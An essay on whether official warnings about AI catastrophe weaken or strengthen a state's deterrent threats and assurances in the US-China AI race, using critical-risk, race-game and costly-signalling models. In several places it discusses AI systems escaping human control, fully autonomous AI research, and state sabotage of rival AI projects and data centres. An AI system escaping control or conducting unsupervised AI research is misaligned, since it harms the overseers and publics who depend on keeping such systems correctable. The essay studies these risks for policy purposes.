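# Does public caution about AI risk weaken or strengthen a state's credibility?

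## Caution, credibility and the two positions

In international relations, a state's credibility is how far others believe it will do what it has threatened or promised. Scholars developed the idea mainly for war and nuclear weapons, and some now apply it to artificial intelligence. A government competing with a rival for the lead in AI may come to believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, for instance if a very capable system escaped human control. It then has to decide whether to say so publicly, and whether to back its words with limits on its own AI work. Public caution means official statements that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, whether or not the government acts on them.

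According to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), by September 2026 worry about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping. If an American president said at such a meeting that AI might kill everyone, Xi could conclude that the president would give way under pressure. Xi could also conclude that an American offer to stop if China stops was sincere.

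### The terms

Resolve is how much loss and risk a state is willing to accept to get its way. In a dispute over chip exports, a government that would endure a long trade war before yielding has more resolve than one that would yield within a month.

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a response that makes it not worth doing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes a case in which the United States would commit itself to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if a foreign state stole the weights of an American model (the numbers that make up a trained AI system). Assurance is a promise not to harm or exploit another state, such as a pledge never to use AI to disable China's nuclear forces. Deterrence requires assurance, according to the summary of Thomas Schelling, the classic theorist of coercion, in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial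 Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025). A threat must be clear and affect something the adversary values, and the adversary must believe in both the capability and the resolve behind it. The adversary must also believe that it will be spared if it complies, because a state that expects punishment either way has no reason to hold back.

Cheap talk is a statement that a state can make and break without penalty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives private diplomatic assurances as the standard case, since an ambassador who privately says that Washington means no harm risks very little if that proves false. A costly signal is an act that others believe because a state with different intentions would lose too much by doing it. A government that opened its largest data centres to foreign inspectors would be sending one, since a state planning a secret sprint would want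 to keep inspectors out. An audience cost is the penalty a leader faces, at home or abroad, for making a public commitment and not following through, such as the votes a president loses after announcing a ceiling on AI training and then breaking it. Reputation is what others believe about a state's future conduct based on its past conduct. If a state has cheated on an arms treaty, others will put less trust in its signature on an AI treaty.

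### Credibility belongs to a particular threat or promise

A rival judges whether a state will carry out a particular threat or keep a particular promise, and the same statement can make one more believable and the other less. People often talk about credibility as a single stock that rises and falls, which hides this difference. Suppose the US government declares that losing control of advanced AI could end in human extinction.

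| What Washington has said it will do | Likely effect of the warning on belief | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Threat: race on without limits unless China accepts a treaty | Weaker | Washington would be running the very risk it has just described |
| Threat: disable a Chinese AI project that is slipping out of control | Stronger | Washington has said that such a project endangers its own survival |
| Threat: impose sanctions for the theft of model weights | Little change | Sanctions do not add to the danger from AI |
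| Promise: stop if China stops | Stronger | A frightened government would want to stop |
| Promise: never use AI to dominate China | Little change | Fear of an accident says little about ambition |

These entries are based on reasoning, and no experiments on AI support them. The one about disabling a rival's project needs the most care. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call the threat to disable such a project Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They argue that a rival racing towards a monopoly on powerful AI threatens other states' survival whether it keeps control of the system or loses it, so those states will act to disable the project. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the threat deters only if the racing state believes there is a substantial risk of sabotage or military escalation.

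A public warning about AI could make a threat to attack a rival's data centres more credible. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless. A government that has spent years calling the activity deadly has at least made clear that it does not consider it harmless. But attacking a nuclear-armed state's data centres risks nuclear war, and a government that seems afraid of catastrophe in general will look less likely to order such an attack. The warning therefore strengthens the threat only if others believe the government's fear is about AI in particular.

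### The weakness position and the sincerity position

One view, which can be called the weakness position, is that open fear shows low resolve and invites pressure. Suppose the United States and China are negotiating a cap on the largest training runs, and American officials have said for a year that uncontrolled AI could kill everyone. Chinese negotiators can reason that a government which believes this will concede a lot to get the cap. So they hold out, ask Washington to lift its export controls on advanced chips first, and expect the Americans to slow down anyway if the talks stall.

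The parts of this argument are easier to find than a writer who applies all of it to AI. One part is Schelling's requirement of resolve. Another is a passage by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, about officials who might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. A state known to have such officials would be hard to coerce, while one that has ruled out taking that risk looks like the side that will stop first. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, come closest to the full argument in policy terms. They want a mutual agreement to slow AI down, but they expect China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and conclude that to get a deal the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade.

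The sincerity position is that binding safety commitments show real concern and so make a state's promises believable. A commitment is binding if it limits the state's own AI activity and either others can check it or the state would suffer for breaking it. A state that thinks advanced AI is harmless has a great deal to gain from signing a limit and secretly ignoring it. A state that fears losing control of what it builds has less to gain, so a rival who is convinced of that fear has grounds to trust the promise. The commitment has to bind because a state that planned to cheat would profess the same fear, so words alone will not convince the rival.

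Rendall and colleagues hold a version of this view. They propose that states share research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and argue that sharing would signal cooperative intentions. They cite a Cold War precedent, in which the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They add that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligent system. That is a good reason to share, but it also weakens the signal, because a state bent on dominance would share for the same reason.

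Patell and Guest make the fullest case for assurance, though they discuss a different promise. They worry that China or Russia might attack the United States pre-emptively for fear that it would use powerful AI to destroy them as states, which they call "trampling". They want Washington to commit credibly not to do so. Against the objection that this would be a concession to adversaries, they argue that it would spare the United States a ruinous war, and that the country sometimes shaped its nuclear forces for stability instead of victory during the Cold War. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances about superintelligence. Patell and Guest concede that any single measure would probably be inadequate. But they argue that because rivals are unsure whether such dominance is even possible,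 the United States need only keep their fear below the point at which they would go to war.

The two positions usually do not contradict each other, because one is about threats and the other about promises. They conflict in the case that matters most for AI diplomacy, bargaining over a mutual limit, where a government must both threaten to continue if the other side refuses and promise to stop if it agrees. Warning publicly about AI risk makes the promise easier to believe and the threat harder to believe. Dismissing the risk has the opposite effect. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has announced its pursuit of "global AI dominance" while showing little concern for whether a superintelligent system would be properly aligned. Beijing has good reason to believe that such a government would keep racing, but little reason to believe it would keep a promise to stop.

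### Losing the lead and losing face

People often conflate two complaints about caution. The first, about capability, is that caution makes a state lose its technical lead. The second, about resolve, is that it makes rivals doubt the state's will. Either can happen without the other. If American AI fell two years behind, Washington might fully intend to carry out a threatened cyberattack but lack the tools. If Washington kept its lead but had told the world how much it dreaded escalation, rivals might still not take the threat seriously.

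The prominent opponents of a slowdown mostly make the capability complaint. When company leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump said that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), also in *Global Times*, cites Reuters as reporting that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would lose the competitive edge to China, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted AI labs held accountable, stressed staying ahead in the race.

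In his *Washington Post* column *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) explains the mechanism with an argument from Chris Brose, the president of the defence firm Anduril. Better AI helps to build better AI, so a country that falls behind may never catch up, whereas in the Cold War the United States could always have built more missiles. Thiessen writes that Americans might "panic", but the harm he expects from panic is losing the lead in AI.

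The objection that caution lets rivals catch up in capability is also the older one in Congress. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes technology lobbyists who argued that strict safety rules would give America's lead to China, and quotes a legislator who feared "ceding ground". It reports a similar argument in Beijing, where the government retreated from stricter safety proposals amid talk that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security. Rebuttals also concern capability. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that the case against pacing misreads Beijing's capabilities.

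None of these opponents rests their case on the argument that Beijing would stop believing American threats because Americans had admitted to being afraid, though someone may well have made it. As a claim about resolve, the weakness position is therefore mainly an inference from the theory of crises and nuclear deterrence. Evidence that the United States would lose its lead if it slowed down does not confirm that claim.

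### Warnings, limits and who makes them

"Caution" also covers three different kinds of conduct. One is a warning, a statement that AI could be catastrophic. A warning does not slow any laboratory by itself, so the capability complaint barely applies to it. Any harm it does comes from what rivals infer about the state's resolve.

A unilateral limit is a restriction that a state places on its own AI work whatever others do, such as a ceiling on the computing power of a training run. The capability complaint applies most strongly to such limits. But the lost capability might also make a limit believable, since a state that cared only about winning would not accept the loss. If Vagle is right that the United States has less to fear from pacing than opponents of pacing think, Washington would give up less by adopting a limit, so Beijing would also learn less from it.

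A verified mutual limit binds both sides and lets each check on the other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification as any process or tool that makes each side more confident that the other is complying, usually by catching breaches, and it assumes that states might spend billions of dollars on evading such checks. If the checks work, both sides can slow down together without either losing ground. Patell and Guest explain that checks on a country's AI are hard to build because a rival would have to be satisfied about the systems it knows of and also that no secret ones exist, which might require tracking large amounts of computing power inside the other country. A limit that freezes both sides where they stand also faces a political difficulty, because it preserves the American lead, an outcome Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject.

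Finally, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slowdown in September 2026, but company heads cannot make commitments for the United States. Martin writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the three leaders' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, cautions that companies' motives may diverge from those of their home governments.

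Rivals may not distinguish between a state's companies and its government. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated the Go-playing program AlphaGo, built by the company DeepMind, as an extension of American state power. Similarly, the Chinese experts in Qi's article saw the executives' call for a slowdown and the officials' refusal as two versions of one policy, aimed at containing China.

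## How fear of catastrophe affects a threat in theory

The argument that public caution weakens a state's credibility draws on the study of nuclear crises. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), the text of a 1959 lecture, treats a threat as a game between two players. The threatened side chooses whether to resist or comply, and the threatener chooses whether to punish or accept the result. Punishing usually hurts the threatener too, so a threat starts out somewhat implausible, and the threatener has to make it plausible enough to work. The more risk the other side is willing to bear, the more plausible the threat must be, and fear of catastrophe changes that willingness.

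### Critical risk

Take a state that must either stand firm in a dispute or back down. Let W be the value it puts on winning, B the value of backing down and D the value of disaster, with W the highest of the three and D the lowest. If it stands firm and the chance of disaster is p, it can expect (1 − p)W + pD on average. It should stand firm as long as that is at least as good as B, which works out as

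p ≤ (W − B) / (W − D)

The fraction on the right is the critical risk, the highest chance of disaster at which a state would still rather stand firm than back down. Powell's *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003) derives the same fraction, calls it resolve, and cites Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's *Conflict among Nations* (1977) for a longer discussion.

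With W = 10, B = 0 and D = −90, the critical risk is 10/100, or 0.10, so the state will accept up to a one-in-ten chance of disaster. If its leaders decide that the disaster would be about twice as bad, so that D = −190 and nothing else changes, the critical risk drops to 10/200, or 0.05. A leader who says publicly that the disaster would be worse than people think, as the Soviet premier Georgy Malenkov did about nuclear war in 1954, seems to be announcing such a drop.

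The rival can then exploit the state's lower critical risk. Ellsberg (1970), in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, described the coercer's problem as raising the other side's perceived risk above its critical risk. Before the warning, a rival had to create a perceived risk of more than 10 per cent to make this state yield. Afterwards, more than 5 per cent is enough.

But the loss is relative to the rival's tolerance for risk. If the rival also started at 0.10, it now has twice the warner's tolerance. If it comes to share the fear, so that its own D falls to −190, both sides are at 0.05. A government therefore loses relative advantage if it frightens only itself, but not if it also convinces its rival of the danger.

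Fear of a disaster directly affects a threat only if the dispute might cause that disaster. Fear of losing control of AI lowers D in a contest over who will stop training first. It does not affect a confrontation over Taiwan, where the disaster would be a war between nuclear powers, unless the rival takes it as a sign of general timidity.

Fear can also lower B, the value of backing down, if yielding means leaving a reckless rival to build the dangerous system alone. With D at −190, lowering B from 0 to −10 raises the critical risk back to 20/200, or 0.10.

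### Brinkmanship when resolve is uncertain

Threats of nuclear war between nuclear powers are hard to believe, because no sane government would deliberately start a war that would destroy it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) proposed the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a government raises the risk of war instead of threatening to start one. A passenger who threatens to capsize a rowing boat and drown everyone won't be believed, but one who starts rocking it may get the others to row. Schelling described brinkmanship as deliberately stepping onto a slope that gets steeper towards a chasm, where a person may slip despite trying not to and drag down anyone on the same rope.

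Schelling insisted that a state cannot raise the risk just by talking about it, and has to do something that leaves everyone a little less sure of keeping control. A government that wanted to use an AI race in this way would have to race, perhaps with fewer safety tests than it would like, and offer to stop when its rival accepted a limit. It could do so even after describing the danger in public, at least for a while, because the tactic requires only that it tolerate a small risk. Powell argues that critics often miss this about nuclear crises, in which states are very reluctant to raise the risk but even more so to back down. He cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who found that leading American officials in the Cuban missile crisis thought nuclear war could come without a cold-blooded decision by either side, and accepted some risk of it anyway.

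Powell models such a crisis as an auction in which states bid risk instead of money. The state willing to hang on longer wins, and both sides run the level of risk at which the loser quits. Because the loser runs this risk too, a state that is sure to lose should not bid. If both sides know which of them is more resolute, the less resolute one gives way at the start and there is no crisis.

This result supports the most worrying version of the argument that public fear weakens a state. If a government's public fear made it clear that its rival was more resolute, the government would lose disputes before they became crises, and outsiders would see only a series of concessions. In Powell's model, a state also does better when its rival believes it is more resolute, so a reputation for fear hurts a state even if its fear is exaggerated.

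In Powell's model, crises are most dangerous when neither side knows who is more resolute, so a warning that reveals this reduces the chance of disaster even though it weakens the warner's position. States also run less risk than their critical risks suggest. In one of Powell's examples, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's critical risk is 10 per cent or less. A state whose own critical risk is 10 per cent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent, because holding out longer would only slightly improve its chance of winning. If its critical risk fell to 5 per cent without its rival noticing, the risk it ran would fall by less than 1.5 percentage points, so a lower critical risk would hurt the state mainly if its rival noticed.

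*Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (Powell, 1987) models a crisis as a sequence of moves by states that are unsure of each other's resolve. In this model, the state with the weakest resolve sometimes prevails, and some states are more likely to escalate when their adversary is more resolute. Earlier work on critical risk had suggested the reverse.

Shared fear of catastrophe can also make a threat less credible. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, models a defender that must decide, after a challenger has moved, whether to give way or fight a conventional war that could turn nuclear by accident. A higher risk of accident makes the war worse for both. This helps the defender if war would otherwise not be bad enough to deter the challenger. But if the defender's problem is being willing to fight at all, the added risk means it must arm more heavily to keep its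 threat believable. A state deciding how to answer a rival that has already begun to sprint for advanced AI is in much the same position as this defender.

### The race game

A simple game shows when a state would answer such a sprint. Two states each choose between restraint and racing, so each faces four possible outcomes: mutual restraint (R), leading alone (T), falling behind (S) and mutual racing (P). The letters come from the prisoner's dilemma, where they stand for reward, temptation, sucker's payoff and punishment.

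Once a rival has started racing, a state can get only S or P, so it will carry out a threat to race in reply only if P exceeds S. If the rival holds back, the state can get only R or T, so it will keep an unenforced promise to hold back as well only if R exceeds T.

| Game | Payoffs, higher is better | Race if the rival races? | Hold back if the rival holds back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T 4, R 3, P 2, S 1 | Yes | No |
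| Chicken | T 4, R 3, S 1, P 0 | No | No |
| Stag hunt | R 3, T 2, P 1, S 0 | Yes | Yes |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state's threat to race is credible, but it doesn't restrain the rival, because the state would race even if the rival held back. In chicken, mutual racing is the worst outcome for both, so a state gives way to a rival that has already committed to racing. The game becomes a stag hunt for a state that thinks even a lone leader might lose control of what it builds, because this fear lowers the payoff from racing alone (T) below the payoff from mutual restraint (R). The state can then credibly threaten to race if its rival races and promise to hold back if its rival does.

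People who think public caution weakens a state's credibility assume that the worried state has the payoffs of a game of chicken and the unworried state has those of a prisoner's dilemma. The unworried state races because it gets 4 rather than 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 rather than 1 if its rival races. The worried state then gets 0 if it races and 1 if it holds back, so it holds back. The unworried state can work this out in advance and take the lead unopposed.

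*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar case in a more detailed model, in which each state either pauses its work on superintelligence or races at a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. In this case, called Subversion, the leading state fears catastrophe and pauses, while the laggard worries less and races to overtake it.

Roussel and colleagues' model gives each state two thresholds for how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be. Above the cooperation threshold, a state would rather pause if its rival pauses (R > T). Above the unilateral break threshold, it would pause even if its rival raced (S > P). In the region they call Trust, both states have passed the first threshold but not the second, so fear has made their promises to pause believable without weakening their threats to race.

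Public caution weakens a state's threat to race only if it makes the state value racing alongside its rival (P) less than letting the rival race alone (S). That depends on how much danger the state thinks its own racing adds. Suppose that, without a catastrophe, mutual racing is worth 10 to the state and falling behind is worth 0. The state puts the chance of catastrophe at 15 per cent if both race and 10 per cent if only the rival races, so it thinks its own racing adds 5 percentage points. The risk is still 10 per cent when it holds back because an AI that escaped the rival's control would endanger everybody.

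- If catastrophe counts as −90, mutual racing is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 90 = −5 and falling behind is worth −9, so the state would race.
- If catastrophe counts as −190, the two figures are −20 and −19, so it would narrowly prefer to fall behind.
- If catastrophe counts as −190 but the state puts the danger from the rival's lone sprint at 12 per cent, falling behind is worth −22.8 and it would race after all.

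Fear of a rival's unsafe AI thus lowers S along with P. If a state thought its own racing added nothing to the danger, no amount of fear would destroy its threat. A state that thought it was the more careful developer might even believe that joining the race made catastrophe less likely, and more fear would then make it more eager to race.

Some models put all the risk on the side that takes it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the payoffs in each round are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, so two players who always race do better than two who always play safe if racing carries no lasting danger. But racers also accumulate a private risk of losing what they have earned. Over a whole game, two safe players expect 59 each, while two racers each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding the loss. Mutual racing is therefore worse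 once the risk passes about 13 per cent.

A private risk like this reduces P but not S, which supports the weakness position. Roussel and colleagues instead treat uncontrolled superintelligence as a public cost that falls on both the developer and its rival. That seems closer to what officials mean when they warn of human extinction, and it makes the weakness position harder to defend.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence puts states in a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which they would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they believed others would. They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. If a superintelligent system would give its owner a decisive advantage over the armies of great powers, losing control of it would threaten the state that built it, and rivals would have reason to attack the project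 before it was finished.

Their conclusion requires P, the payoff when both states race, to stay above S, the payoff for holding back while the rival races. The dangers they describe lower P. The condition still holds for a government that fears domination by a superintelligent rival more than an accident or a war, but a government that fears an accident most might stay out of the race whatever its rival did. Roussel and colleagues point to a different difficulty. In their model, racing is the only stable outcome when two states are almost level and both care more about the first mover's advantage than about catastrophe, because R, the payoff when both hold back, never rises above T, the payoff for racing alone.

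### Threats to stop a rival's project

Fear of an AI catastrophe strengthens a threat to stop someone else's AI project, because backing down means letting the project continue. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, *Superintelligence Strategy* envisages sabotage ranging from covert interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centres. The sabotage might set off a war, which is the disaster in this contest.

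A government that considers the project harmless puts B at about 0. With W = 10 and D = −190, it would accept a risk of war of up to 5 per cent to stop the project. A government that expects the project either to escape control or to leave the country at the rival's mercy might put B at −90. It would then accept a risk of up to 100/200, or 50 per cent.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three claims about China threatening the United States. The first is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. The second is that China therefore takes action that delays American development by at least six months. The third is that the United States then backs down instead of risking a world war. Delaney rates the claims at about 70, 60 and 60 per cent, each assuming that the ones before it hold, which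 gives about 25 per cent for all three.

Public warnings mainly affect the expectation of losing power. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, and a government that doubts this has little reason to risk a war over it. American caution could also make it easier for Washington to back down, because a president who stopped under pressure could say the United States was slowing down because of its own safety worries.

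Critics object that the threat has no clear trigger. Delaney observes that a country could enlarge its training runs little by little and never give its rival an obvious moment to act. In their AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Khoja name one trigger, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. They reply to the worry that this might take only days or weeks by saying that most projections allow months or years. They also deny that deterrence needs precise limits. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a nationwide blackout, whereas a laboratory could hand over its research to AI in small steps, so Delaney's objection still holds for the gradual case.

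Escalation is the other main worry. China might reasonably expect fierce retaliation for an attack on American soil, especially if Washington had publicly promised it, and Delaney adds that Americans might take a Chinese threat for a bluff because Beijing did little after many of its past "final warnings". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race for superintelligence creates this danger whether or not anyone adopts their proposal. They want states to agree on steps of escalation, talk regularly about red lines and allow inspections, while *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building data centres far from cities. These measures might make sabotage less likely to start a war, but whether a frightened government would dare to attempt it would still depend on how bad it thinks the rival's success would be.

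Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, make the more basic objection that a state loses about as much by giving up an AI project as by having it sabotaged, so a determined rival may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that sabotage might not stop such a rival, but they expect the threat to steer it towards less risky methods and force it to spend money on protection instead of research. This is a weaker form of deterrence than their label suggests, since it would change how a rival races without necessarily preventing a race.

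The fear behind such threats need not be accurate. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, James Fearon argues that AI as capable as people in every area will not let any state escape nuclear retaliation. On the same question, Karl Mueller separates what the technology can do from what leaders believe. A government that wrongly thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear forces might still attack.

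### What the models leave out

Nobody has measured W, B and D for an actual government, or T, R, P and S for an actual AI race. Ellsberg regarded these values as subjective and concluded that successful blackmail was an art. Even well-informed officials misjudge them. Ellsberg took part in American decision-making in both the Cuban missile crisis and the escalation in Vietnam. He wrote that many officials thought North Vietnam had less at stake than the United States, just as the Soviet Union had seemed to in Cuba. They were mistaken, and the bombing failed to coerce Hanoi.

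The models also assume that states are consistently rational, an assumption that is hard to reconcile with threats of mutual ruin. *Perfect Deterrence Theory* contends that one standard account of the long peace between nuclear powers works only if states are rational when others deter them and irrational when they threaten mutual destruction themselves. A government that calls an AI race suicidal and also threatens to join one asks its rival to accept the same combination. The models also treat each state as a single player, but Delaney points out that private companies make many of the key decisions about American AI.

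Above all, these models do not show that speeches change rivals' minds. In Powell's auction, a number represents how tough each side believes the other to be. Changing that number changes the outcome, but the model does not link it to anything a president has said. Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements, government actions and opinion polls as signs that people increasingly fear uncontrolled AI. But polls of Americans are poor evidence of what Beijing believes an American president would risk.

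*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models a crisis in which a threatened state can do more than back down or refuse to. With these options, diplomatic statements alone can change what others think of a state's intentions. States that come to see another as hostile may arm, look for allies or strike first, so a hostile statement can be dangerous to make. An admission of fear about AI gives other states no obvious reason to do any of these things, and it takes experiments to find out whether foreign observers see it as weakness.

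## When a safety commitment is a believable signal in theory

A government that wants rivals to believe its warnings about AI can cap its own training runs, let foreigners inspect its data centres or stake its leaders' reputations on a promise. Such an act is a believable signal only if a government planning to speed up AI development in secret would refuse to do the same.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

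After 1945 the United States promised to defend countries all over the world, and it needed others to believe it would go to war for them. According to Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Schelling proposed in the 1950s that a state can make its commitments more credible by tying its own hands.

The political scientist James Fearon later built models of the idea. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) treats a crisis as a war of attrition. Either leader can end it at any time by attacking or by giving way, or can let it escalate further. Giving way brings an audience cost, which grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. Leaders who don't mean to fight do best to back down early, while the audience cost is still low, so staying in gives opponents some evidence that a leader is serious.

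*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) compares two ways to send a costly signal. A state ties its hands when it creates a penalty that it will suffer only if it breaks its word, and it sinks costs when it spends something now that it can't get back. A president ties hands by promising voters and allies never to exceed a ceiling on AI training, and sinks costs by spending five billion dollars on testing laboratories. A government that keeps its promise never suffers the penalty, and in Fearon's model states do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs. But tying hands also makes war more likely, because a leader who has publicly committed to standing firm may have to fight if challenged anyway. A government tied to a training ceiling would face a similar trap if a rival exceeded the ceiling first.

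Many real acts both sink costs and tie hands. Slantchev (2005) observes in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilising troops costs money whatever happens, and also ties a state's hands by improving its odds of winning a war. In Slantchev's model a state can sometimes bluff by mobilising, which earlier models had ruled out for signals that only sink costs or only tie hands.

### Quek's four mechanisms

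Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorts the costs of signals by when the state incurs them and whether they depend on what it does afterwards. This gives four combinations, two of which Fearon had already described. The other two are instalment costs and reducible costs. Instalment costs come later, whatever the state does. If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend the host, construction is a sunk cost, and the guards and upkeep are instalment costs. Reducible costs come immediately, but the state can offset them later by keeping its word. When Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba in 1962, he also evacuated military families from the American base at Guantánamo. The evacuation was an immediate burden, but it would have made a war less costly.

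*Decoding Intentions*, by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (CSET, October 2023), applies Quek's four mechanisms to AI. It seems to have been the first work to do so, though *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* had analysed AI development in terms of signals earlier that year. The measures in this table come from *Decoding Intentions*.

| Mechanism | When the state pays | Does the cost depend on keeping its word? | AI safety measure |
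|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Large investment in test facilities |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | Continuing to account for the AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it can recover the cost by keeping its word | Investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret |

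The last entry, investment in understanding models, fits Quek's definition only loosely, because a state that secretly raced would also profit from the research and so recover its investment. A deposit that a third party returned only if the state stayed under a training cap would fit better. Chip accounting has a different weakness, since a government can stop doing it. Quek recognises this problem with instalments and suggests that a state may have to tie its hands to make them believable.

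### Who would sign

Suppose a state is either sincere about limiting AI or a would-be racer, and its rival can't tell which. Being trusted is worth 10 to either kind, perhaps because a trusting rival lifts trade restrictions. To earn that trust, the state has to accept inspections and a cap on the computing power it uses for training. A sincere state would lose 4 by accepting, through inconvenience and leaked secrets, while a racer would lose 14 because it must also hide or give up its planned sprint.

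A sincere state gains 6 by signing, while a racer would lose 4 and so refuses. A rival that initially thought the two kinds equally likely can therefore conclude that any state that signs is sincere. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium. It depends on the difference between the two kinds' costs, not on how large the costs are. If signing cost both kinds 8, both would sign, and if it cost both 12, neither would.

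Now suppose that trust also lets the racer pursue dominance unopposed, worth another 100 to it. Signing would then bring the racer 110 at a cost of 14, so it signs too. Because both kinds of state sign, the rival learns nothing from a signature and still thinks the odds are even. To separate the two kinds again, the commitment would have to cost a racer more than 110 and a sincere state less than 10. Extra spending can't do that, because it costs both kinds the same.

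### Promises that must survive a shift in power

*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, deals with this harder case, in which an American promise not to trample adversaries has to hold even after AI has made the United States dominant. The paper describes a "power shift" problem, in which Washington's behavior today, while others can still hurt it, may be little evidence of how it would behave once they can't. Penalties that look large today might also seem trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer. The paper also describes a "type shift" problem, in which governments and the people in them change. One president's sincere promise doesn't bind the next, and power might change the person who made it.

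In their model, the rival decides whether to start a preventive war before the United States gains its advantage. If the rival would lose 20 from war and 100 from being trampled, it will hold back only while it thinks the chance of being trampled is at most 20/100, or one in five. So even a government that has proved its good intentions beyond doubt cannot reassure a rival that thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance those intentions will turn aggressive.

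Sunk costs fail completely as signals of restraint in this model. Suppose that the United States would also lose 20 in a preventive war, and that dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing extra to a restrained one. A restrained government would spend up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would spend up to 120, because it would avoid the war and also get to dominate. An aggressive government will therefore pay any sum that a restrained one would. Instalment costs fail for the same reason. Patell and Guest do allow that heavy spending might help indirectly, if voters would be angrier with a leader who broke a promise after wasting money on it.

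Tying hands can work only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain from dominance, here 100. An aggressive government would then sign and also keep its word. The rival would learn nothing about what Washington really wanted, but could still trust the promise. A strong enough commitment is therefore believable even from a government with no real concern, contrary to the sincerity position, which holds that binding commitments are believable because they reveal such concern. However, Patell and Guest find that signing does reveal intentions if an aggressive government would rather fight at once than bind itself, because it fears leaving its advantage unused and letting the rival catch up.

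Ordinary audience costs are probably much smaller than the gains from dominance. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit. Other governments usually punish a state that cheats by refusing to deal with it later, but a dominant state might not care. Patell and Guest think cheating would still have some downside, since a country that prospered by out-innovating its rivals might rather keep doing so than rule as a tyrant. They doubt this would be enough on its own.

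They therefore consider stronger commitment devices. In an escrow arrangement, the United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. If the assets were returned on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then. Patell and Guest suggest housing American AI chips in a country over which Washington has little control. American companies could use the chips remotely as long as the United States kept its promise, and the host could seize or destroy them if it didn't. But the deposit would have to be enormous to outweigh the benefits of dominance, and a country with overwhelming military power might be able to take it back by force. If the host could destroy the chips quickly, the United States would at least have to attack the host and the rival at the same time.

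A foreclosure guarantee would instead remove the option of trampling. The United States might build AI systems that can't design decisive weapons, or that refuse to no matter who asks. This would be the most convincing assurance if it worked, but developers can't yet make AI systems reliably refuse requests. Even a system with no weapons skills could speed up research that later produced weapons, or help build a successor without the same restrictions. Preventing this could mean giving up much useful science.

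Patell and Guest also propose milder measures, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more say over first strikes. They would combine several of these, though some could backfire. For instance, announcing special oversight of AI-derived weapons might lead Beijing to expect that such weapons are coming.

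### When the rival doubts that dominance is possible

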